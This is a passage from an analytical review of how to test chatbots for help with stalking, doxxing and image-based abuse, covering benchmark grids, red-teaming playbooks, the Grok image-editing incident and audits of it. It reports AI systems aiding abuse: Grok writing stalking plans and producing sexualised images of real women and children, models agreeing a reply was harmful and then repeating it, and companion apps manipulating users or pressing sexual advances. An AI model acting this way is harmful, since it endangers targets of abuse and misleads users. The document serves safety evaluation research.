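Four of the systems refused fewer than 1% of the requests, so the grid added little to the overall figure. It was more useful for ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused 91% and 97%. Of the 54 requests Claude complied with, 30 concerned a spouse or live-in partner and only one concerned a stranger. Claude complied with 9% of monitoring requests but less than 2% of requests for any other kind of abuse. ChatGPT complied with 19% of requests about a long-term partner and 3% of those about a stranger. Both systems were therefore least safe in the relationships where much of this abuse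 happens.

The team wrote 300 pairs of requests, identical except for how they described the target, to check that the relationship itself made the difference. Calling the target a wife, fiancée or partner instead of a stranger or acquaintance made ChatGPT comply 4.4 times as often and Claude 10.8 times as often. The team drew these pairs mainly from situations in which the systems had already failed, so the multipliers do not apply to requests in general.

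The failures were also repeatable, and correcting a chatbot in one conversation evidently does not protect the target in the next. When the researchers told Claude and ChatGPT that a response was harmful, both agreed every time. A week later the researchers sent the same requests in new conversations, and Claude complied with all 54 and ChatGPT with 140 of 142.

All six systems are now a year old, and the researchers asked them for justifications rather than practical help, using single messages. They could test the later stages of abuse with little effort by including a phrase saying that the target had blocked the user. But the results can't show whether a model would still take the block into account if the user had mentioned it ten turns earlier.

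### Building a larger grid

A grid for stalking, doxxing and image-based abuse would need more tactics and at least some real conversations. The table builds up an example one feature at a time. Each new feature multiplies the number of cells, or distinct combinations to test.

| Feature | Values | Number of cells so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | Locating someone; monitoring them; unwanted contact; exposing private details; sexual images; threats | 6 |
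| Relationship | Partner; former partner; acquaintance; stranger | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| Stage | Before the target objects; after a clear no; after a block, a move or a protection order | 24 × 3 = 72 |
| Framing | No reason given; presented as concern; openly hostile | 72 × 3 = 216 |
| Mode | Single request; conversation | 216 × 2 = 432 |

Testers need several cases per cell to estimate the failure rate in each one, because a single case shows only whether the model failed on that case. At 30 per cell, the benchmark would need 12,960 cases. Even then, a model that passed all 30 cases in a cell could have a true failure rate of nearly 10% there.

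Adding a third mode, for agents that can search the web, would increase the grid from 432 cells to 648. Responses can also vary by language. In *Same violence, different answer*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) asked seven models, in nine languages, to help a woman write a letter apologising to her partner for not letting him track her. Two models never wrote the letter. The other five together refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese. Running the 432 cells in all nine languages would bring the total to 3,888.

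A standard way to shrink a grid like this in software testing is to choose a small set of cases in which every pair of values appears at least once. Testers who do this assume that most faults come from a single value or from two values together. *ASTRAL* (2025) describes a tool that generates safety tests automatically and measures coverage across the category of harm, the writing style and the persuasion technique. It proposes this kind of combinatorial testing to pick a representative subset.

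The five features in the table have 125 possible pairs of values, and each case contains ten of them. Testers need at least 24 cases to cover every pair, because there are 24 pairs of a tactic and a relationship and each case can contain only one of those. If they rotate the stages, framings and modes carefully, 24 cases are enough, far fewer than 12,960.

But pairwise coverage can miss failures that depend on three values at once. A model might help with monitoring only when the target is the user's partner and the user presents it as concern. The 24 cases would include every pair of these values, but might not include all three together. They can cover at most a third of the 72 combinations of tactic, relationship and stage.

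Such a small set also gives a poor estimate of failure rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 54 of the 1,600 requests in the Barcelona grid, and more than 40% of random samples of 24 of those requests would contain no failures. If a case fails, any of its ten pairs could be responsible, or none of them. Pairwise coverage is useful for a first sweep, which can reveal that a model is weak against a whole tactic, but finding no failures is not good evidence that the model is safe.

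### Whether the tests cost too much

Conversations between people and chatbots take a long time to collect and grade. STAR took 3,236 hours of participants' time, or about 23 minutes per conversation. Half the cells in the example grid require conversations. At 30 per cell, that is 6,480 conversations, or roughly 2,500 hours for one model. The developer may release a new version before the testers finish. The work can also harm the people who do it. Kim points out that researchers who study abuse repeatedly read toxic and traumatic material and may become desensitised to it.

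The workload is more manageable if testers don't fill every cell equally. They can start with the 24 pairwise cases, about half of them conversations, which would take around five hours at STAR's pace. Then they can add cases around each failure, and around the situations that specialists consider most dangerous, even if the model passed. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using automated tools to explore the combinations while people concentrate on the difficult cases. Once written, scripts take little effort to rerun on each new version.

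Twenty-four cases is also not many more than the roughly 18 that AIR-Bench has for each specific risk. A general benchmark could therefore include a small pairwise set for these harms and leave the full grid to specialists. This would lose some depth, but buyers and regulators would get a separate result for stalking in a benchmark they already consult.

### Whether invented conversations resemble real ones

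The objection about realism is harder to answer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who carried out 165 customer-service tasks that researchers normally give to simulated users. On a 0-to-100 scale of similarity to real people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike. They also gave most of their information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

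In customer service, this made the agents look more successful than they were with real customers, and in a test for abuse it would probably make models look safer than they are. A simulated stalker may accept a refusal that a real one would keep arguing with, and may reveal the whole plan in the first message, which gives the model an easy reason to refuse. The gap between simulated and real users could well be wider for abuse, because nobody in that study was angry about a rejection or fixated on another person.

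One partial remedy is to use several simulators. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 of them with real users on coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap. Combining simulators with different habits came closer to real behaviour than using one alone. This helps with variety, but it would not produce a behaviour that all of the simulators lack.

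Human red teamers do not fully solve the problem either, because people paid to break a rule behave differently from people who want something from a chatbot. Weidinger and colleagues compared three sets of red-teaming conversations with real conversations that users had flagged as undesirable, and none of the three overlapped entirely with the flagged ones.

Even so, an imperfect conversation can test things that a single message can't, such as whether a model's later replies reflect that the target has said no. Realism matters most when testers use the results to estimate how often a model will help real users commit abuse, and less when they compare two models on the same script, provided that the script contains the tactics and excuses that abusers use. Building a script from harassing posts, as Padhi and colleagues did, or from the features in a grid doesn't guarantee that it will contain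 them, because much of this abuse happens in private, where only the people involved see how it develops.

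## The view that survivors and specialists in violence against women should write the categories

A benchmark can only contain the kinds of abuse its writers thought of. Survivors and the specialists who support them know the most about abuse that happens in private, so proponents of this view want them to write the categories before engineers turn the categories into tests. RAINN's *AI tech-enabled sexual abuse*, a statement from a US organisation for survivors of sexual violence, calls for tools that draw on survivors' expertise from the start.

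McGlynn and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in *Invisible No More*. They argue that AI companies and governments concentrate on weapons and loss of control while chatbots are already helping men abuse women. They want the law to require risk assessments that specifically cover violence against women and girls, and they want a public institute to oversee red teaming.

### What survivors and specialists know

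Some of what survivors and specialists know changes how a harm should be defined. A category defined by nudity would leave out a picture of a woman in a bikini, but Eva Blum-Dumontet of Chayn, a charity that supports survivors, told McGlynn and colleagues that in some communities such a picture could serve as a justification for "honour-based" violence. One woman had told the charity that a picture could get her killed.

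*There is nothing fake about the harm*, a study of sexual deepfake survivors' experiences, found that much of their distress came from having to prove that the images were fabricated. Older definitions of image-based abuse cover real intimate pictures created or released without the subject's consent, so they miss this harm. A category based on survivors' accounts would also include requests to make a fake more believable, for example by writing a false story to go with it.

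Our Wave's *Are AI tools safe for survivors* outlines a benchmark for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that survivors would help to evaluate. Among other things, it would test how a chatbot responds to someone who has not yet put a name to what happened to them. An engineer testing for help with coercive control would probably use that term in the prompts, but a person in that position would not. The benchmark is still a proposal and has no results.

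Specialists also criticize how companies divide up the work. An interviewee from the technology sector told McGlynn and colleagues that someone responsible for an issue that spans several policies typically has to argue with four experts, each committed to a single area. Violence against women falls under adult content, child safety and harassment at once, so it can end up as nobody's priority. General benchmarks similarly split these harms across categories.

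*Invisible No More* is itself mostly the work of academics. The project lasted five months, too short a time to interview survivors safely. The researchers instead spoke to organisations that support survivors, including Refuge and the Revenge Porn Helpline, so their list might differ from one survivors would have drawn up.

### Four roles for a chatbot

McGlynn and colleagues classify abuse by the chatbot's role in it. They do this to draw attention to design decisions, which developers control. The table uses their examples, and the last column adds what each role would require of a tester.

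| Role | What the chatbot does | Example | What a test would have to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-driven | Starts the abuse without being asked | Replika, a companion app, kept making sexual advances after users objected | What the chatbot does in an ordinary conversation, and whether it stops when told to |
| Chatbot-enabled | Helps or encourages a user to abuse someone | Grok wrote a plan for stalking a former partner | What help it gives, how closely it fits a particular person, and what it adds unasked |
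| Chatbot-simulated | Acts out abuse with the user in a role-play | Chub AI, a site for user-made characters, offered "rape" and "incest" as tags for new ones | How the scene develops, whom it depicts, and whether the chatbot ever breaks it off |
| Chatbot-normalising | Excuses abuse or makes it seem acceptable | Replika agreed with an insult about women in general | Whether it endorses, challenges or ignores the attitude |

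Benchmarks usually pair a harmful request with a verdict on the response, which suits only chatbot-enabled abuse. In chatbot-driven abuse, the target is often the user, and there may be no harmful request. A tester could hold a friendly conversation, object if it turns sexual, and count how many more advances follow. McGlynn and colleagues cite a Harvard Business School study of 1,200 farewell messages on six companion apps, which found emotional manipulation in 37% of the replies, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. Replies from one app, Flourish, contained none, which suggests that the others could avoid it too.

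The test also has to continue after the user leaves. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* reports that the Grok app sends push notifications to continue sexual scenarios. A tester who prompts the model through an API would not receive these notifications.

The roles overlap. If a companion app sends an unprompted message proposing sexual role-play, McGlynn and colleagues would count it as potentially both driven and simulated, so a benchmark based on their scheme would need to allow several labels per case. It would also need a second set of labels for the kind of abuse, because "chatbot-enabled" covers stalking, harassment and child grooming, and a single score for all three would hide differences as much as an average over a general list.

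### Stalking and the limits of current safeguards

The chapter on chatbot-enabled abuse shows what specialists would add to a stalking test. When investigators asked Grok how someone might stalk a former partner, it produced a staged plan that ran from just after the break-up to physical violence. In another test, about a university classmate, the plan became more specific once they named the university and said the classmate was an athlete, because Grok could search public schedules and profiles. A test case about an invented person with no online presence could not reveal the effect of these searches.

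Emma Pickering of Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity with a team for technology-facilitated abuse, told McGlynn and colleagues that chatbots had offered her team further suggestions after answering a question about stalking. A grader who checks only whether the model answered the question would miss these suggestions, which might give an abuser new ideas.

In an American case, a former friend of the victim built chatbots that impersonated her, gave them her personal details and had them invite men to her home. Strangers began to arrive outside her house, and the offender was convicted of stalking. The abuse was also doxxing, and it did not require stalking advice from a model. To cover such cases, testers would have to check whether a platform lets users build a sexual character out of a real person's details.

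McGlynn and colleagues attribute failures like these partly to how safeguards work. Content filters, like single-request tests, tend to judge one message at a time. Developers filter training data mainly for illegal material, which leaves in a lot of lawful text that excuses controlling behaviour. Red teams may include nobody who knows about violence against women. The researchers acknowledge that companies keep much of the technical detail private.

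One of their explanations doesn't fit their evidence. They report tests in which requests for help with stalking got the same answers whether the user expressed curiosity, affection or an open intention to stalk. They blame safeguards that refuse only when harmful intent is clear. But if the open requests also got help, the chatbot was failing even when the intent was clear. A benchmark should include requests with and without stated intent, since failing to detect hidden intent and helping despite stated intent would need different fixes.

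Companies may also learn little about stalking from their own users. Another interviewee said their company treats what people type to its chatbot as private and scans it only for child sexual abuse material. Such a company has to get realistic cases from elsewhere, and services such as Refuge are an obvious source.

### Whether researchers have overlooked the problem

McGlynn and colleagues also reviewed the existing research. They searched seven academic databases and general search engines for work that combined a term for the technology, such as "chatbot" or "ChatGPT", with a term for harm, such as "harass" or "stalk". By the end of January 2026 they had 2,345 records, of which only 16 were relevant. Four of the 16 were reports by organisations such as UNESCO.

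The other 12 were academic studies, and only five had been peer-reviewed. Six were about Replika alone. Only Wyer and Black (2025), in *Algorithmic bias*, explicitly treated their subject as violence against women. They found that OpenAI's GPT-3 models repeated myths about rape. Five more studies touched on gender or the wider context. The remaining six described conduct that McGlynn and colleagues themselves classified as violence against women, using the definition in the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty.

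They call this "epistemic invisibility", meaning that researchers lack the concepts to recognise a harm even when looking at it. This is a stronger claim than that too few people study the subject, and the review supports it less well.

The review's search terms may have missed relevant work. They include "chatbot", "conversational agent" and "GenAI", but not "dox" or the terms that most safety researchers use, "language model" and "LLM". AIR-Bench, which has entries for doxxing and non-consensual nudity, was apparently not among the 16 studies, since it tested Claude, which is not on the review's list of chatbots those studies covered. The title and keywords of the study by Wyer and Black contain none of the listed terms for the technology, so the search must have found it through its abstract, its full text or some other route.

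The team was looking for harm, so it reasonably left out studies of chatbots that support victims. There are enough of those studies for a separate review, and *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (2026) provides one for partner violence and sexual violence. So researchers have connected chatbots with violence against women, but more often as a possible remedy than as a cause.

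The absence of a gendered label also doesn't show that researchers failed to see a harm. Among the 12 studies, one classified some of Replika's messages as sexual misconduct and another tested whether models would help users harass people. The researchers in both cases plainly thought this conduct was harmful. A fair but narrower criticism is that their work mostly lacked an analysis of why women are so often the targets.

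Better support for this view is that none of the five general benchmark lists compared earlier has an entry for stalking, though all were meant to be comprehensive. The gap may be closing, since several studies from 2026, including the 320-situation grid by Lyu and colleagues, describe their subject as gender-based violence.

### UNESCO's red-teaming exercise

Organisations without engineers can also test chatbots. To mark the International Day for the Elimination of Violence against Women, UNESCO and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI, ran an exercise in which senior diplomats and UNESCO staff did the testing. *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Chowdhury, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) is a playbook for other groups based on that exercise.

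Under the playbook, subject specialists choose a narrow question, help write the scenarios and take part in the final evaluation. They need no technical skills. A facilitator runs the event, with about one assistant for every 20 participants, and technical experts provide the testing platform. The model's developers may attend but must not control the process. Chowdhury and colleagues count personal experience as a form of expertise, so survivors could serve as specialists, with psychological support available.

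The playbook describes two tasks, both using fill-in-the-blank sentences. In one, which tests for unintended bias, participants ask a chatbot to assess a student's aptitude for a subject, then change the student's name and gender and compare the answers. In the published example, the chatbot predicted that David could excel further in mathematics, and that Chineme, with the same record, could grow if she had opportunities to build her confidence.

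The other task tests whether a chatbot will help with deliberate abuse. Participants ask for insults in several languages about a woman journalist's work, then try a man's name to see whether the abuse changes. In the example, the chatbot supplied the insults. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that a harasser could post them from many fake accounts to make it look as though many people were attacking her.

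These examples are illustrations rather than measurements. The comparison between David and Chineme uses one answer for each, and a chatbot often words its answers differently when asked the same thing twice. Chineme is also an Igbo name from Nigeria and David is not, so the chatbot may have been responding to ethnicity rather than gender. To isolate gender, testers would need many pairs of names from the same background and repeated answers for each name. The playbook does warn against condemning a system because of one biased answer, and it recommends that independent reviewers check the results.

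The exercise still shows how a specialist's concern can become a test that anyone can run. UNESCO had surveyed 901 women journalists in 125 countries and found that 73% had experienced online violence, which is a good reason to include journalists as targets. None of the five general lists would have led a tester to include them. However, neither task concerns stalking, and diplomats do not obviously know more than engineers about how stalking works. A group that followed the playbook with staff from a stalking helpline would come closer to what supporters of this view want.

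### How to measure normalising

Researchers may be able to measure whether a chatbot makes abuse seem acceptable, because psychologists have measured similar attitudes in people for decades. The Illinois Rape Myth Acceptance Scale, a widely used questionnaire, measures belief in rape myths, which are false beliefs that blame victims, excuse perpetrators or deny that some assaults count as assault. PsyPost's *Psychologists identify myths that predict the willingness to share* (2022) describes a version for image-based abuse that 816 students completed. One item is about whether women should feel flattered when a partner shows other people nude pictures of them.

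A tester could give a chatbot the same statements, but a model may recognise a well-known questionnaire and produce the approved answers. Short stories are harder to recognise as tests. In a 2026 study, Peleg-Koriat and colleagues used scenarios about intimate images shared without consent to test whether language models blame the victim. Lyu and colleagues report that the scenarios varied in how involved the survivor had been, how long the relationship had lasted and the level of exposure.

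With this design, nobody has to decide in advance how much blame is too much. None of those features makes the survivor responsible for somebody else's decision to share the image, so the blame assigned to her should stay the same in every version. If, for example, a model rated her blame at 1 out of 10 when she had no part in making the picture and 4 when she took it herself, the three-point gap would be evidence of victim-blaming, whatever the right rating is. With two values for each of the three features, a tester would need only eight versions of the story.

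Studies of people offer a comparison for how much a model blames victims. Adair and Senn (2026), in *The Role of Rape Myth Acceptance, Situational Context, and Gender*, examined how belief in rape myths and the circumstances of the abuse relate to people's views of victims and perpetrators. A model that blames victims less than the average person does is mildly reassuring, but it may still be worse than a friend who knows something about abuse, and it answers far more people.

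Ratings of blame also leave out ordinary conversation, where a user might complain that an ex is overreacting about a photo, and the grader has to read free text. *Understanding Discussions of Sexual Assault in Young Women* offers a usable method. The researchers looked for 11 common myths in posts on a peer-support app and recorded separately whether a post debunked one. A grader for chatbots would need the same distinction, because a reply that quotes a myth to correct it contains many of the same words as one that endorses it.

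These methods measure the content of a model's replies, not their effect on users. In the student study, students who believed the myths more strongly were also more willing to share someone's images, though this doesn't prove that one causes the other. Researchers could study this effect by having people read different chatbot replies and then complete the questionnaire. Until someone does, a normalising score is better treated as a warning sign than as a measure of harm.

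### Whether a gendered frame misses other targets

Critics object that categories written around violence against women will overlook men, and people whose abuse has more to do with their sexuality or race. McGlynn and colleagues reply that their focus does not exclude anyone. They point out that most users of companion apps are men, so men are often the targets of chatbot-driven sexual harassment.

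The objection has some force, because existing tools have this gap. The item about feeling flattered mentions only women, and the researchers who studied the peer-support app had to add the myth that men cannot be raped. Lyu and colleagues used "wife", "girlfriend" and "fiancée" for most of the partners in their matched pairs, so their results provide little evidence about requests that target a husband. *Examining perceptions of blame and homophobia* found that men blamed victims of image-based abuse more in same-sex cases than in heterosexual ones, while women did not. A model trained on human writing could have learned that prejudice, and a test with only straight women as targets would not detect it. Eaton (2025) studied how a victim's race and gender affect people's views of sexual deepfakes, and testers could vary race too.

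Testers can keep the specialists' categories of abuse tactics while varying who the target is. A gendered analysis needs these comparisons, because showing that a model protects women less requires testing requests about men too. In one of the 12 studies in the review, Roberto Balestri asked ChatGPT and Gemini for help with the same violent act against a woman and against a man. Varying the target adds test cases, but a small sample of the extra combinations would be enough to reveal a big difference.

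### Lawful speech and fiction

The full breadth of "simulated" and "normalising" abuse is harder to defend. Novelists write about rape, adults have violent fantasies they never act on, and survivors sometimes write about what happened to them. In most countries, people are also free to hold ugly opinions about women. A benchmark that counted every such conversation as a failure would push developers to refuse much lawful speech. McGlynn and colleagues cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations in which sexual role-play made up more than 12%, so a broad category could affect many users.

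They answer that a role-play differs from a book because the chatbot takes part, adapts to the user and never objects. They fear that this desensitises users and lets them rehearse abuse, and that companies may then train new models on the conversations. These risks are plausible, but their study did not measure them. They concede that English law is unsettled, since obscenity and communications offences could cover some of these role-plays but prosecutions seem unlikely, and they ask the government to review it.

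A benchmark can measure conduct without recommending a ban, so it does not have to wait for that review. It needs narrower categories than "simulated abuse", however. The case for counting a role-play as a failure is strong when it sexualises a child or depicts a real, identifiable person. It is also strong when the chatbot continues after the user has asked it to stop, or moves from the story to practical advice about someone the user knows. The case is much weaker for an invented scene between adult characters, which testers could report separately or leave out.

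To judge whether a response normalises abuse, the grader can ask whose view the chatbot is expressing. A villain in a story may believe that a woman deserved to have her pictures shared. If the chatbot tells a user the same thing in its own voice about his former girlfriend, it is giving bad advice about a real person. It can disagree with him without refusing to talk.

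## The view that products should be audited as people use them

Most benchmarks test a model on its own, but the product an abuser uses may also have web search and an image tool, and it may publish its answers where strangers can see them. Supporters of product audits want testers to examine all of this together, along with how the company responds to reports of abuse.

Image-based abuse is their clearest example. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out that an abuser once had to find a tool, obtain a picture of the target, generate the new image in private and post it somewhere else. On X, a user can make the request in a reply to a woman's own post, and Grok publishes the altered picture in the same thread. A test of the image model would not cover this publication, which exposes the picture to the target and anyone reading her posts.

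A platform's enforcement can fail even when its model refuses harmful requests, and measuring the model's refusal rate would not detect this. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X. Reports made through the platform's process for non-consensual nudity led to no removals within three weeks, while copyright complaints led to quick removals.

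*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) identifies 11 kinds of technology that support nonconsensual AI-generated intimate images, including the search engines and app stores where people find the tools and the payment processors that make the business profitable. An audit of one chatbot covers only a few of these.

Whether a regulator has any power over a chatbot can also depend on the chatbot's search and publishing features. According to *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a briefing by the law firm Katten, Britain's Online Safety Act treats an AI-generated picture on a social network like any other post by a user. But the act does not cover a chatbot that interacts only with its user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

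### The Grok image incident

In December 2025, xAI introduced image editing for Grok on X. From late December, users flooded Grok's account with requests to alter photos of real women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis and sexual poses (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, The New York Times).

On 9 January 2026, X restricted image generation and editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced technical restrictions meant to stop users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website.

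Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, India sent X a formal notice and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom began investigating X on 12 January, and CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, followed. The European Commission announced a formal investigation on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

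The two main investigations have moved much more slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows that the regulator had narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, which include intimate image abuse, but had not yet issued a provisional notice, the step before a final decision. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission had not decided its case either by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) wrote about it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. A European Union ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week, and Vergnolle questions whether a new rule will achieve more than vigorous enforcement of the existing ones.

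The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people even after users said the subjects had not consented. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Grok's website still hosted such material, which disappeared after journalists asked about it. Retesting the model would not have found images it had made months earlier.

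Companies can also define the product to exclude the risky part. Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports that X produced under the Digital Services Act and found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk, although X had built it into the platform. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the Commission should stop platforms from choosing which integrated services to assess. An outside auditor would have less reason to exclude Grok but also less access to data, as the researchers who studied Grok discovered.

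### How many images Grok made

The best-known estimate, from the British non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate, is that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January. The centre drew a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from that period, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes. Its researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each image was photorealistic and sexualised and how old the person looked, according to the security news site Red Hot Cyber. The centre's results table, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, lists 12,995 sexualised images, or 65% of the sample. The estimate of 3 million comes from applying that share to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period.

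The centre also estimated that about 23,000 of the images were sexualised pictures of people who appeared to be children. That is about 0.5% of the total, which implies that the sample contained only about 100 of them. Sampling error could therefore move the estimate by about 20% in either direction, and any mistakes the model made about age would add to the uncertainty. The estimate of 3 million is much less sensitive to sampling error because it is based on thousands of images.

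The centre's estimate does not measure abuse. An Agence France-Presse report carried by LexisNexis notes that the centre did not say how many of the images lacked the subject's consent, and some users may have asked for pictures of themselves. For The New York Times, Conger and colleagues separately estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, which The Decoder says Grok posted over nine days. Their estimate supports the general scale, but it does not show how many images lacked consent either.

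*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, covered a slightly earlier period, from 25 December to 1 January. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to label 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users. The model labelled 53% of them as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and a manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. Women made up 81% of the people shown this way. About 2% of all the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed that group by hand and identified 30 images of girls and young women in minimal attire, some apparently very young.

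Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, at least a quarter of which asked for an image. Nearly all of the 50,000 were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. This suggests that many of the pictures showed somebody other than the requester, but doesn't prove it, because the figure also includes people asking Grok questions and people who had posted someone else's photo.

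### Fontana and colleagues' sample of two million conversations

Both audits took place during or soon after the worst of the incident. Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied what happened after X's changes and examined users' requests as well as the pictures.

Fontana and colleagues first asked X for data under the Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request public platform data, but X declined. They then created ten accounts solely to collect data. They used these accounts to visit the page of Grok's public replies at random times each day and save the most recent conversations, usually about 20 per visit. They acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they collected 2,039,067 conversations containing about 5.9 million posts. The method yields a roughly random sample of Grok's public activity.

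Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of the conversations, and the images were still available for 50,041 of these. The researchers used Qwen3.5, an open model that can process both text and images, to check whether the user in each of these conversations had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and whether Grok had provided it. Qwen3.5 flagged 2,643 conversations as meeting both conditions. One researcher reviewed all of them and confirmed 1,526, so more than four in ten were false alarms. The team used only one reviewer to limit the number of people exposed to the material.

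The 1,526 cases make up 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations. In 57 of the cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Leaving these out gives 1,469 cases, or 2.94%. The researchers could not verify anyone's identity, so they report the two percentages as a range.

This range reflects only the treatment of those 57 cases. Sampling error would add about 0.15 percentage points in each direction, which is more than the width of the range. Missed cases could change the estimate more. To check the model, three of the researchers labelled 200 conversations, half of which it had flagged. Their agreement was substantial, with a kappa of about 0.73. The model caught about 98% of the cases that most of them recognised, which means it missed one in this sample. But if it had also missed one in every 100 of the roughly 47,400 unflagged conversations in the full set, there would be about 470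 more cases, and the estimate would be 4%. A single miss is far too little evidence to establish that rate, but it does mean that the published range looks more precise than it is.

The share also depends on the denominator. Confirmed cases were 3% of the conversations with an image but less than 0.1% of all conversations, most of which had nothing to do with images. Neither figure is an attack success rate. If Grok refused a request, it made no image, and the conversation was not among the 50,041. The result could have been 3% whether Grok refused nine in ten abusive requests or almost none.

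#### What users asked for

Fontana and colleagues used another program to sort the confirmed requests into 11 types. Three-quarters of the conversations combined two or more types. The most common were requests to make clothing more revealing (60%), to change it to a sexualised outfit (54%) and to remove clothing or otherwise increase nudity (42%). Other requests were to change the person's pose or body, or to add another person to the scene.

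Many of these edits look harmless on their own, as a stalker's separate requests often do. An instruction to change a dress may come from someone selling dresses. Fontana and colleagues therefore argue that a safeguard has to check the original picture, the instruction and the result together. They admit that their own count has a related weakness, because they left the labellers to decide what "intimate" means, which varies between communities.

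#### Who the targets were

In 86% of cases, users targeted a single person. Of all targets, 81% appeared to be women or girls and 19% men or boys. A model classified the targets, and its gender labels matched the researchers' own 99.5% of the time.

The model did much worse at identifying a target's public or private role, which it got right only 52% of the time. Content creators made up 25% of the targets, celebrities 24% and private individuals 23%. Fontana and colleagues call the figure for private individuals conservative, since some people in other groups may also have been private, but the model could also have counted lesser-known performers as private. The study shows that users targeted private people but does not establish how often they did so.

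The confirmed cases came from 839 users, about 4% of those who had requested images. Of these, 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active for 20%. If X had suspended those nine accounts before the study began, about 300 of the 1,526 cases might not have occurred, even with no change to the model. This concentration of abuse is probably the study's best evidence for auditing products, because a benchmark has no users and so cannot measure it.

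### Why 3% and 3 million cannot be compared

The table shows why it would be wrong to conclude from these studies that sexualised images fell from 65% of Grok's output to 3%.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Bouchaud | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 9 January | 25 December to 1 January | 19 February to 27 March |
| Who could use image editing through Grok's account | All users, until the last day | All users | Paying subscribers |
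| Unit | An image | An image | A conversation with at least one image |
| Number examined | 20,000 | 20,000 | 50,041 |
| What counted | A sexualised image | A person in minimal attire | An explicit request for an intimate image of a real person, which Grok fulfilled |
| Who decided | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini, with 100 images checked by hand | Qwen3.5, then a person for every flagged case |
| Result | 65%, or about 3 million | 53% | 2.94% to 3.05% |

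Fontana and colleagues used the narrowest definition. It would exclude a swimwear advertisement with an invented model, which Bouchaud could count as minimal attire. Multiplying their 3% by the 4.6 million images from the winter would not give the number of abusive images, because the 3% applies to a later version of the product with different users. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the changes, and they say they cannot tell whether this abuse increased, decreased or stayed the same.

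There is better evidence that something improved on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), an update to Bouchaud's report, found that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The timing makes the cause uncertain. X had restricted the feature to paying subscribers a few days earlier. It announced the technical restrictions only on 14 January, so they may have contributed little to the fall unless X introduced them before announcing them. An outside auditor can see that the output changed but often can't tell which safeguard changed it.

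### Smaller tests of stalking advice

No one has published an audit of stalking advice on anything like this scale. Chatbots usually give such advice in private, so auditors can't collect it from a public page and have to ask for it themselves.

Reporters at Futurism tested Grok as people use it in December 2025. Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking* describes the tests, which produced the plan for following a university classmate that McGlynn and colleagues cite. The reporters also asked how to approach a celebrity, then told Grok that the celebrity was their girlfriend and was ignoring them. Grok's responses treated this as true and later suggested places where they might find her, citing recent posts by fans as the source. Without search, the model would have had no recent posts to use.

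In another test, the reporters asked Grok about meeting a professional athlete at his house. Grok declined to help with a visit but still gave information about the house and suggested other places where they might run into him. A grader who looked only at the refusal would have recorded a pass. Earlier that week, Futurism had reported that Grok would disclose people's home addresses.

The reporters gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. None of the four provided a plan for stalking a former partner. They either refused outright or encouraged the user to seek mental health care. The four chatbots also resisted the prompts about approaching particular people. This comparison is the most useful part of the article, because it shows that a company could offer a popular chatbot at the time that didn't answer such requests the way Grok did.

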